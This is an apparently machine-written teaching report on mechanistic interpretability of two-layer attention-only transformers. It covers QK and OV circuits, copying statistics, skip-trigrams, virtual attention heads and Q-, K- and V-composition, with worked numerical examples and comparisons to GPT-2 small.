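# Teaching attention-head composition with two-layer attention-only transformers

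## Transformers, attention heads and the small models used for teaching

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what algorithm it runs. They often compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code. Nearly all language models today are transformers, and courses in the field usually start with a transformer that has only two layers, both made up entirely of attention, the mechanism that moves information from one place in a text to another. In a model this small, students can find examples of composition, in which an attention head in the second layer uses the output of a head in the first. The standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that lets the model continue a passage it has already seen once.

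The approach goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an article from the AI company Anthropic. Teachers have since built on it. The slides of Heidelberg University's *Fundamentals* end with review questions that range from the basic parts of a transformer to what a second attention layer makes possible. A companion set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes this research, has students write the weights of attention heads by hand so that they work through every step of the mechanism.

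### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that this report uses as its example of an ordinary transformer, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word and the space before it usually form a single token. Rarer words can split when the space is missing. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is a single token in mid-sentence but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. For each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

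The first step is the embedding, a matrix W_E that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. The token's vector is the initial value of the residual stream at its position, and each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Nothing else carries information from one layer to the next. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, which an analyst can separate into its terms.

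The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no inherent meaning. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that has the stream as its input or output to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. People who study weights therefore multiply matrices together instead of examining single entries.

At the end comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U that turns the final stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. A function called softmax converts a list of scores s into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

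p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

A transformer with no layers consists of just these two matrices, and its logits come from the product W_U W_E. That product is a table with a row and a column for every token. It can only capture which token tends to follow the present one ("Obama" after "Barack", say), and training pushes it towards those statistics. A student can multiply the two matrices and look up the prediction for any token without running the model on text. This is the simplest form of weight-level analysis, which the two-layer exercises extend.

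GPT-2 small is awkward even here. Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that OpenAI tied its embedding and unembedding, so W_U is W_E transposed. Their product is therefore symmetric, and the direct path boosts "B after A" exactly as much as "A after B". Language isn't symmetric in this way. For example, " The" often follows a full stop, but a full stop hardly ever follows " The". The rest of GPT-2 small has to correct for the symmetry, so its token table is less informative on its own than the same table in a model with separate matrices.

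### Attention heads

Attention heads are the only components that can move information between positions. For a destination position i, a head multiplies the stream there, x_i, by a matrix W_Q to get a query. At every position j up to and including i, it multiplies the stream by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices maps the 768-dimensional stream to a vector of 64 numbers.

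The dot product of the query at i with the key at j is an attention score. (GPT-2 also divides it by 8, the square root of 64.) Softmax over the source positions j then turns the scores into attention weights A_ij. The head averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which takes 64 dimensions back to 768:

output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j)

The model adds the head's output to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, while values and output weights determine what information it moves from them to position i. Once the attention weights A_ij are fixed, the rest of the formula is matrix multiplication.

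Because attention weights sum to one, a head can't attend to nothing. Developers therefore train many models with a special token at the start of every text, which a head can attend to when it finds no match elsewhere, though OpenAI trained GPT-2 without one. Nanda trained all the toy models described below with such a token, and warns that they will probably break without it.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 4.11 is the twelfth head in the fifth layer. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so none of them can use another's result. Composition therefore needs an earlier head and a later one, and a two-layer model is the smallest that has both. Heads in different layers don't always compose, because each head reads and writes only small slices of the residual stream, and two heads whose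 slices don't overlap have no effect on each other.

### MLPs and LayerNorm

An ordinary transformer has two more parts. The first is an MLP, which follows attention in each layer and acts on every position separately. Loosely, it processes the information that attention has brought to that position. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the stream's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 (the "neurons"), puts each through a curved function called GELU, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768.

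LayerNorm comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the stream vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division is easy to absorb into neighbouring matrices, because the divisor depends on the text. Nearly every large language model has a normalization step like this, and Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) count it as an obstacle to interpretability in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

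### Why the MLPs went

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for studying transformers without MLPs. First, attention was new to this kind of work, which had previously dealt with image networks that have neurons but no attention heads, and leaving the neurons out made the mathematics much cleaner. Second, they had tried to understand MLP layers and mostly failed. They found neurons much harder than heads to form hypotheses about, except for some neurons about 5% of the way into a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

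With attention patterns held fixed, a route from the embedding through one head, then another, to the unembedding is a product of matrices that can be multiplied out to a single matrix. If the route includes an MLP, the GELU prevents this. A neuron's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each, so one can't assign each input a fixed effect and keep multiplying.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the removal of MLPs "a very dramatic simplification" and the lack of progress on them a major weakness. In a follow-up comment from February 2023, Chris Olah, who led the project, still named this lack of progress as the paper's biggest weakness. The paper describes its other two simplifications, ignoring biases and LayerNorm, as fairly superficial.

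"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies small models mainly to find patterns that recur in large ones. Heads in a full transformer still read from and write to the same kind of stream, so some circuits should run through attention alone, and a person who has learned to recognise such a circuit in two layers could look for it in ninety-six. As evidence, the paper reports many induction heads in large models, built on the same connection to a previous-token head as in the toy models. Still, this approach was expected to explain only part of a large model. MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 57 million parameters in MLPs and 28 million in attention, excluding embeddings. Since many heads also interact with MLPs, the paper puts the share of a model that one can understand through attention alone at less than the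 remaining third.

### Three small models and GPT-2 small

At least three models are called "the two-layer attention-only model", and their differences affect what a student can learn from the weights.

Anthropic's original models have zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. A second model, attn-only-2l, is one of twelve toy models that Nanda trained and released through TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers. The twelve have one to four layers, with or without MLPs, and all are 512 wide. Nanda trained them on 22 billion tokens, four fifths of it web text and the rest Python code. A third two-layer model comes from the introductory interpretability notebook of ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety. McDougall's *attn_only_2L_half* is the public copy of its weights.

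| | Anthropic's models | attn-only-2l | ARENA's model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | typically 12 of 64 dimensions; one example with 32 of 128 | 8, if they have the usual 64 dimensions | 12 of 64 dimensions | 12 of 64 dimensions |
| Width of the stream | typically 768 | 512 | 768 | 768 |
| MLPs | none | none | none | one per layer |
| LayerNorm | yes, but left out of the equations | yes | none | yes |
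| Biases | left out of the equations | inspect the loaded weights | no setting in the configuration; inspect the loaded weights | on queries, keys, values and outputs |
| How position enters | fixed sine waves, added only for queries and keys | inspect the loaded configuration | learned vectors, added only for queries and keys | learned vectors, added to the stream at the start |

Two columns have gaps that a student should fill before relying on the model. Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, the page that appears to host the weights of attn-only-2l, has no model card. The figure of eight heads follows from the convention that heads times head size equals width. A student can check the biases by loading either model and seeing whether the bias vectors are zero. Value and output biases matter little in an attention-only model, since they mostly end up as constant shifts in the logits. A key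 bias has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to a query's score at every source position, and a shift shared by all the scores doesn't change the softmax. A query bias needs more care, because it can raise the scores of some source positions more than others and so change where a head attends.

LayerNorm is the entry most likely to mislead readers. Anthropic's models have it but the article's equations omit it, so the equations match the models only up to a scaling factor that changes with the text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, note that attn-only-2l also has it, before the layers and again at the end. Only ARENA's model has no LayerNorm, so once the first layer's attention patterns are known, the second layer's attention scores can be computed exactly from products of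 weight matrices (plus the position vectors and any biases). The lack of LayerNorm makes it the best of the three for learning the algebra, but also the least like GPT-2 small.

The models also handle position differently. In ARENA's model and in Anthropic's, position affects where a head attends but is never added to the stream, so no head can read a position vector from it and pass it on. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector directly to the stream at each of its 1,024 possible positions, as *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* describes. Elhage and colleagues observe that a model with positions in its stream can build an induction head in a second way, which their own models could not use.

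ARENA's model has about 83.5 million parameters, but 77 million of them are in the embedding and unembedding. The two attention layers, which students analyze, have only 4.7 million.

### The question

A student who finishes one of these courses has learned to explain a model by multiplying the right weight matrices. The product shows which head feeds which and what the pair computes, without running the model on any text. This method is attractive because, as Yamagiwa and colleagues argue, a fact about the weights doesn't depend on a choice of input, whereas studying a model on chosen sentences shows only what it does on those sentences.

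GPT-2 small is a reasonable model to try this on. Its residual stream and heads are the same size as those in ARENA's model, so a student can run much of their code on it unchanged. But ARENA's model has only 144 ways to pair a head with one in an earlier layer, while GPT-2 small has 9,504. In every one of these pairs, at least one MLP lies between the two heads, and each head's input passes through a LayerNorm. How much of the weight-based account still holds in such a model, and at which step does a student's analysis start to give wrong answers?

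## QK and OV circuits: reading one head from its weights

An attention head has four weight matrices, but its behaviour depends on only two products of them. The QK circuit, W_Q^T W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it moves from those positions. Both products follow from the formulas for a head in a few lines of algebra.

### From four matrices to two

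At position i, a head adds W_O Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j) to the residual stream. Each attention weight A_ij is a single number, so W_O can move inside the sum:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

In GPT-2 small, W_OV = W_O W_V is a 768-by-768 matrix. It acts on the vector at every position in the same way, and the attention weights A mix the results. If the residual stream's vectors are the columns of a matrix X, the head's whole output is W_OV X A^T. W_OV changes each column separately and A^T blends the columns, so the two steps can be done in either order. Elhage and colleagues write the pair as A ⊗ W_O W_V, where the tensor product ⊗ joins an operation on positions to an operation on vectors.

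The attention score is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. This matrix treats the destination and the source differently, so swapping them usually changes the score. In GPT-2 small, the query bias b_Q adds a term, b_Q^T W_K x_j, that doesn't depend on the destination.

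This form is useful only for reading the weights. Running a model in it would be inefficient, because W_OV has about 590,000 entries, six times as many as W_O and W_V combined.

### Why the products mean something when the factors don't

Many pairs of W_V and W_O have exactly the same effect. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix R, replacing W_V with R W_V and W_O with W_O R^-1 changes the value vectors but not the head's output, because R^-1 R cancels in the product. Similarly, R W_Q and (R^-1)^T W_K give the same attention scores as W_Q and W_K. The solutions on the Transformer Circuits Thread mention this for rotations, since students who write a head by hand can arrive at different matrices and all be right. All these versions of the head have the same W_QK and W_OV, but their query vectors differ, so a single number in a query vector has no meaning of its own.

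In the same exercises, students find the rank of the two products, which is the number of independent directions a matrix can output. W_V reduces 768 numbers to 64, and W_O can't restore the lost information, so W_OV has rank at most 64. When the head reads values, it ignores at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and it can write to at most 64. W_QK also has rank at most 64, because each score is computed from a query and a key of that length.

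### From stream vectors to tokens

The rows and columns of W_QK and W_OV still refer to coordinates of the residual stream, so the next step is to extend both matrices until they start and end at tokens, which a person can read. In the first layer of an attention-only model, and leaving position aside, the vector x_j is just the embedding of the token at j. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding gives two tables:

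- W_E^T W_QK W_E has a row for each destination token and a column for each source token. Each entry is an attention score.
- W_U W_OV W_E has a column for each source token and a row for each output token. Each entry is the amount that full attention to the source adds to the output token's logit.

With GPT-2's vocabulary, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64, so students can avoid building it. The OV table, for example, is the product of W_U W_O and W_V W_E, which together have only 6.4 million entries. Multiplying W_U W_O by one column of W_V W_E gives the corresponding column of the table.

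Scores in different rows of the QK table can't be compared directly, because softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. If one row has a score of 5 and another has a score of 3, we can't tell from those scores which destination attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalize the rows.

A head's attention can also depend more on position than on the tokens. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small models on sequences of names. To test one head, Adhikari gave every name the same averaged embedding, and the head still attended about equally to the first two name positions. A table built from token embeddings alone would not show this preference, so one has to add the position vectors to the embeddings on both sides of W_QK.

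In later layers, the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads, which makes composition possible. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has altered the token embeddings by then.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary is "Ann", "Bob" and "to", and the stream has three dimensions. The first is 1 for a name, the second tells the names apart, and the third marks "to":

Ann = (1, 1, 0), Bob = (1, −1, 0), to = (0, 0, 1)

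These are the columns of W_E, and W_U is its transpose. Give the head two-dimensional queries, keys and values, with these weights (semicolons separate rows):

W_Q = [0 0 2; 0 0 0]

W_K = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

W_V = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

W_O = [1 0; 0 2; 0 0]

Multiplying them gives:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K = [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 2 0 0]

W_OV = W_O W_V = [1 0 0; 0 2 0; 0 0 0]

W_QK has rank 1 and W_OV has rank 2. Neither rank can exceed 2 because the head has two dimensions. The single nonzero entry in W_QK connects the "to" coordinate of the destination with the "is a name" coordinate of the source. The following table shows both matrices extended to tokens. It omits the attention scores from "Ann" and "Bob", which are all zero.

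| | Source "Ann" | Source "Bob" | Source "to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score from "to" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on the logit of "Ann" | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect on the logit of "Bob" | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect on the logit of "to" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the token "to", the head attends to names, and each name raises its own logit and lowers the other's. On the text "Ann to", the attention scores at the last position are 2 for "Ann" and 0 for "to". Softmax (without the usual scaling) converts these to weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds 2.64 to the logit of "Ann" and subtracts 0.88 from the logit of "Bob".

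If we rotate the values by a quarter turn and undo the rotation in W_O, the matrices become W_V = [0 −1 0; 1 0 0] and W_O = [0 1; −2 0; 0 0]. The value vector of "Ann" changes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), but the product W_O W_V is still [1 0 0; 0 2 0; 0 0 0], and every number in the table stays the same.

### Detecting a head that copies

Copying is the most common behaviour Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. When a copying head attends to a token, it raises the probability of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. Some heads also copy a word when it is tokenized differently, attending from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and predicting "alph". Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries to find out whether a head copies, so they looked for a single number to summarize them.

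Their choice relies on eigenvectors. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. The example above has eigenvalue 2 for "Ann plus Bob" and 4 for "Ann minus Bob". The minus sign in the second mix corresponds to two camps, each of which raises its own logits and lowers the other's. In a real model, the camps might be singular and plural words. The statistic divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes:

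Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|

The copying score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix has about as many of each, so it scores near 0. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can compute the score quickly from the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O instead of the full table. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in Anthropic's one-layer model copied, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

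A more direct test is to count how many source tokens, each a column of the OV table, raise their own logit more than any other. In the example, both names pass and "to" fails. A looser version also counts tokens whose own logit is among the few raised most, since " The" and "the" are different tokens. The count is easier to interpret than an eigenvalue, and students on ARENA's course compute it for real heads.

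Elhage and colleagues had reservations about the eigenvalue statistic. Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token, although copying does imply positive eigenvalues. For example, the matrix [−1 −2; 3 4] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Such cases arise when the eigenvectors aren't at right angles. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a positive total means only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The researchers were also unsure what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models they saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings without reproducing any particular token. They still considered the statistic strong evidence, though not proof, because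 positive eigenvalues are unlikely by chance and usually matched what they saw by hand.

Even a correct copying score describes only a head's OV circuit, which gives the effect of attending to a token. Attention scores are needed to show whether the head attends to that token where the effect would be useful. *An induction head in disguise*, a beginner's account, examines a small character-level model of Nietzsche's prose with 24 heads. Head 5.0 scored 0.615 on the eigenvalue statistic, while the next highest scored 0.35. Its OV table raised the quotation mark most of all, which suggested that the head had learned to close quotations. Attention patterns on a few handwritten prompts ruled this out, because the head usually attended to the character that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, as an induction head does. The OV table also showed that attending to "(" raised the logit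 of ")", which looked like a rule for closing brackets, but the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not it still needed closing.

### Why two heads may copy together

A head can fail the column test and still be part of a mechanism that copies. Suppose that attending to "Ann" in one head adds 3 to the logit of "Ann", 4 to "Anna" and −1 to "Anne", and in another head adds 3, −2 and 4. Neither head raises "Ann" the most, so both fail the test. If both attend fully to "Ann", the totals are 6, 2 and 3. "Ann" now gets the largest increase because both heads raise its logit, while their effects on the other two names partly cancel.

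Two heads with the same attention pattern act like one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs, with rank up to 128. This helps because a single head has to pass information about 50,257 tokens through 64 numbers, so tokens with similar embeddings interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues mention that models sometimes have a second head with the same pattern. A student who finds two heads with matching attention should add their OV tables before deciding that neither copies. If the patterns differ, the sum is only a rough guide, because each table needs its own attention weight.

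In Adhikari's models, heads with different patterns work together. Each sequence contains two names and then repeats one, and the model must predict the other. This is a schematic version of "When John and Mary …, John gave … to". A one-layer model with one head assigned about 50% probability to each name. With two heads, it was right every time. One head attended to the opening pair of names and had only positive OV eigenvalues, so its score was 1. The other put about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output pointed mostly in the direction of the correct name minus the wrong one. This second head scored 0.55, but interpreting that as "weak copying" would miss the subtraction.

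### Is a one-layer model a table of skip-trigrams?

The two tables suggest a way to describe a whole one-layer model. When a destination token B attends back to a source token A, the head raises the logit of an output token C. Elhage and colleagues call the triple "A … B C" a skip-trigram. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of skip-trigram models, one for each head, plus a table of which tokens tend to follow each token. One skip-trigram their models learned was "Israel … K nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset".

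A head makes some odd errors because it stores its triples in two separate tables, one for A with B and one for A with C. If the same head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" by reading the tables.

The softmax makes a head hard to read from its weights alone, because the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens in the text. On the text "Ann to", the example head gave "Ann" a weight of 0.88. On "Ann Bob to", the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the weight on "Ann" falls to 0.47. The skip-trigram "Ann … to Ann" therefore contributes 1.40 to the logit instead of 2.64, although no entry in either table has changed. The effect of repeating a token also depends on the scores. If a source token scores 10 and its only competitor, a start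 token, scores 0, one copy of the source token already gets nearly all the attention and a second adds almost nothing. If the source token scores 0 and the start token scores 5, a second copy nearly doubles the effect.

Buck Shlegeris, whose argument Adhikari cites, objected that a one-layer transformer can therefore do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. In his example, the model has to predict the last letter of each string in a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. A skip-trigram adds a fixed amount for each earlier letter, so let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F, with any constant preference at Q folded into a and b. The strings that end in T require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d must be greater than zero. The strings that end in F require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same total must also be less than zero, which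 is impossible.

Two attention heads can solve it. In the first, the attention scores from Q are enormous for B, zero for C and D, and hugely negative for A and Q. In its OV table, C raises T, D raises F and B does nothing. When B is present, it absorbs all the attention and the head adds nothing. When the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D and gives the right answer. The second head handles strings that start with B in the same way, with A and B swapped and T and F swapped. The first head's score for B matters because it switches the head off, even though B has no effect on any logit. Shlegeris concluded that one can't understand an attention score without looking at the other scores and at which tokens tend to occur together. A real head might predict related nouns in news articles and switch itself off in computer code by attending to Python keywords.

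One of the framework's authors replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention, much as proteins compete to bind to the same target. A protein that binds strongly can block another, but a table of binding strengths still describes both correctly. The author added that "independent" in the original article referred to the separate heads, not to the triples within one head, but conceded that the four-string behaviour was surprising. The author also defended reading weights without reference to typical text, because an explanation that holds only on familiar text may fail on unusual text, where safety matters most.

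Nobody in this exchange disputes the algebra. Shlegeris is right that a one-layer model isn't a sum of skip-trigrams with fixed effects, and a student who reads it as one will get some predictions wrong. The two tables (with position included) still determine the output exactly if one also computes the softmax for the text. A skip-trigram's effect also depends on other tokens only in a limited way, because adding a token to the text scales down all the existing attention weights by the same factor.

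That last fact is a useful check on reported attention patterns. Adhikari describes the subtracting head as attending to the repeated name and to the other name in the opening pair. In a one-layer model, this can be true only on average over many names, because for any particular pair the repeated name can't change how the head divides its attention between the first two positions. The task also doesn't clearly require more than skip-trigrams if they can depend on position. A fixed, additive rule that raises the logits of the names in the first two places and lowers the logit of the name in third place always gives the right answer, so the four-string language is a cleaner counterexample.

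Later work at Anthropic suggests that the QK half is harder to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model. They found that attention behaviours range continuously in size, rather than falling into one group like single skip-trigrams, which need only one dimension of an OV circuit, and another like copying, which needs many. They also found signs that where information moves is coupled to what information moves. If so, a useful unit of analysis would pair a particular attention pattern with particular content, even though the algebra allows the two to be computed separately. They think the core remaining problem is why models attend where they do.

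## Q-, K- and V-composition defined and told apart

Heads in layer 1 read a residual stream that already contains the output of the twelve heads in layer 0. Heads compose when the later head makes use of that output. There are three kinds of composition because a head multiplies the stream by three input matrices:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries through W_Q.
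- In K-composition, it enters the later head's keys through W_K.
- In V-composition, it enters the later head's values through W_V.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) restates the original definitions in terms of subspaces. Heads compose when the later head's query, key or value matrix "reads in a subspace affected by a previous head".

The query comes from the destination position, while keys and values come from the source positions. Q-composition therefore depends on what earlier heads wrote at the destination, and K- and V-composition on what they wrote at the source. Nanda illustrates all three in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". An earlier component might detect " located" and write at " in" that a place should come next, which a later head then uses to form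 its query (Q-composition). Another component might mark " Tower" as the last token of a name, which helps later positions attend to it (K-composition). A third might write at " Tower" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a later head might carry this to " in" (V-composition).

In the table, superscript 1 stands for the earlier head and superscript 2 for the later one.

| | Where the earlier head wrote | Matrix product | What changes in the later head |
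|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | destination position | (W_QK^2)^T W_OV^1 | where it attends |
| K-composition | source position | W_QK^2 W_OV^1 | where it attends |
| V-composition | source position | W_OV^2 W_OV^1 | what it moves |

One can distinguish V-composition from Q- and K-composition by holding the later head's attention pattern fixed and changing the earlier head's output. If the later head's output still changes, V-composition is the cause.

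### Paths to the logits

The algebra of the two-layer model shows where each kind of composition appears. Let F be the sum of A^1 ⊗ W_OV^1 over the heads in layer 0, and S the sum of A^2 ⊗ W_OV^2 over the heads in layer 1. Each layer adds its output to its input, so layer 0 multiplies the stream by (I + F) and layer 1 by (I + S), where I leaves the stream as it is. Ignoring biases and LayerNorm, the logits come from

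W_U (I + S)(I + F) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U F W_E + W_U S W_E + W_U S F W_E

This step is called path expansion, because each term on the right is a route from the input tokens to the logits. With 12 heads per layer, there are 169 routes:

- One direct path goes from the embedding to the unembedding, as in a model with no layers.
- Twenty-four paths go through a single head, 12 in layer 0 and 12 in layer 1. Each has the same form as a head in a one-layer model, with an OV table W_U W_OV W_E.
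- One hundred and forty-four paths go through a head in layer 0 and then a head in layer 1. These are the V-composition terms.

Q- and K-composition have no terms of their own in this list. They act through the attention patterns A^2, which appear in every term that involves a layer-1 head. A student who reads only the OV tables would miss both kinds of composition.

### Virtual attention heads

Multiplying the two heads in one of the 144 terms gives

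(A^2 ⊗ W_OV^2)(A^1 ⊗ W_OV^1) = (A^2 A^1) ⊗ (W_OV^2 W_OV^1)

The result has the same form as a single head, with A^2 A^1 as its attention pattern and W_OV^2 W_OV^1 as its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. To see why the patterns multiply, follow the information backwards from position i. The later head attends to position j with weight A^2_ij, and the earlier head had brought information to j from position k with weight A^1_jk. Adding up all the intermediate positions gives the total weight from i to k:

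Σ_j A^2_ij A^1_jk

This is the entry of A^2 A^1 in row i and column k. Its rows sum to one, like those of any attention pattern.

Suppose both heads attend mostly to the previous token. On the text "the cat sat", the later head at "sat" attends to "cat", where the earlier head has written information about "the". The virtual head therefore attends mostly to the token two back. If each real head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head puts 0.81 on the token two back, 0.18 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current one. Neither real head's pattern shows any attention from "sat" to "the", so attention to a position doesn't prove that the information came from the token there.

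Virtual heads can also use fewer dimensions. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and 64 dimensions for the information it moves, which is a lot for a small task such as detecting whether a text is in the first or third person. A pair of heads can use only a few of their dimensions for a joint task. For example, the later of two previous-token heads could use 60 of its dimensions for the previous token's embedding and four for what the earlier head wrote at that token's position.

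The number of virtual heads also grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 380,160 triples of heads in different layers, forty times its number of pairs. Partly for this reason, Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads might matter much more in large models than in small ones. They also pointed out that composition allows more abstract patterns, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

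### Paths to an attention score

Q- and K-composition appear when one expands the attention scores of a layer-1 head. The score is x_i^T W_QK x_j, and both stream vectors are now sums of 13 parts, the token's embedding and the outputs of the 12 heads in layer 0. (One can think of the embedding as coming from a thirteenth "identity head", which attends only to its own position and copies everything.) Multiplying out the two sums gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each layer-1 head:

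| Part of the query | Part of the key | Number of terms | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | embedding | 1 | none |
| layer-0 head | embedding | 12 | Q only |
| embedding | layer-0 head | 12 | K only |
| layer-0 head | layer-0 head | 144 | both Q and K |

The total happens to match the number of paths to the logits, which has one factor for each of the two layers. For an attention score, the two factors are instead the number of parts in the stream after layer 0 at the destination and the number at the source. The total also leaves out position. ARENA's and Anthropic's models add a position vector to the input of the queries and keys, so each side has 14 parts and the score has 196 terms.

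If e_k is the embedding of the token at position k, the K-only term for one earlier head is

Σ_k A^1_jk e_i^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 e_k

K-composition involves three positions: the destination i, the source j, and the position k from which the earlier head moved information to j. The later head can therefore attend to j because of the token at k. An induction head uses this to attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. A term with both Q- and K-composition involves four positions, because an earlier head also moves information to i from another position.

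### Why Q- and K-composition don't make virtual heads

In V-composition, the earlier head moves information from position k to an intermediate position, and the later head moves it from there to position i. In Q- or K-composition, the earlier head's output contributes to one of the later head's attention scores. The softmax turns all the scores into attention weights together, so the size of that output's effect depends on the other scores.

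Suppose K-composition adds 3 to the score of one of two source positions. If the two scores were equal before, that source's attention weight rises from 0.50 to 0.95. If its score was 10 lower, its weight rises only from about 0.00005 to 0.0009. The product W_QK^2 W_OV^1 is the same in both cases, so no fixed attention pattern and OV matrix could replace the pair of heads.

The weights still determine the calculation before the softmax. Extending W_QK^2 W_OV^1 to tokens gives W_E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 W_E, a table with a row for each destination token and a column for each token the earlier head might attend to. A student can look up how much a pair adds to the later head's score when the earlier head attends fully to the column's token. Calculating the later head's attention also requires the rest of the text.

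A virtual head also depends on the text, since A^1 and A^2 do. But once these attention patterns are known, its output is a fixed linear function of the embeddings. Q- and K-composition help determine A^2 itself.

### One earlier head, several inputs

The three kinds of composition can occur together, and Nanda notes that one component's output often enters several inputs of a later head. Of the 144 score terms with both Q- and K-composition, 12 have the same layer-0 head on both sides. For example, a previous-token head could feed both the queries and the keys of a later head, which could then attend where the token before the source matches the token before the destination. Removing the previous-token head's output from either side would destroy this match. If each removal eliminated all of the model's accuracy on some task, the effect could not be divided into separate shares for Q- and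 K-composition.

Adhikari tested a case like this on the task of predicting the name that a sequence doesn't repeat. The model had two layers with one head each, so all composition was between the same two heads. Adhikari subtracted the layer-0 output from the input to the later head's queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. There are 60 possible sequences, so if the intact model gets them all right, these drops correspond to 60, 56 and 16 wrong answers.

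With one head per layer, each attention score has four terms. Removing the layer-0 output from the keys leaves the direct and Q-only terms, which were enough for 44 of the 60 sequences. Removing it from the queries leaves the direct and K-only terms, which were enough for almost none. Most answers therefore depended on Q-composition but not on K-composition.

The abstract says that the model composes "primarily through query-key interactions", which is hard to reconcile with the 93% drop for values. The body of the paper instead concludes that the model relies heavily on Q- and V-composition. The attention patterns also suggest V-composition. The layer-0 head attends from the third name to different earlier names, depending on their order. The layer-1 head attends from the last position mostly to the third name, where it can read the information the layer-0 head gathered.

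The drops show that the model needs these inputs, but they are a poor measure of how much information each one carries. A model that had only lost track of which name was repeated could still guess between the two names and get about half the answers right. This model got almost every answer wrong without the layer-0 output in its queries, so the removal probably pushed it towards wrong answers. Its heads are also eight dimensions wide, the same as its residual stream, so the later head has enough dimensions to read everything the earlier one wrote. The heads in GPT-2 small are narrower than its residual stream.

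### Large outputs that have no effect

An earlier head can write a large vector without composing with a given later head. Suppose it writes (0, 0, 50) at a source position, and the later head has W_K = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]. The vector adds nothing to the key because W_K multiplies the third coordinate by zero. The heads therefore don't K-compose through this vector, though they could still V-compose through it if W_V has nonzero weights on that coordinate. The vector also stays in the residual stream, so it can affect the logits directly.

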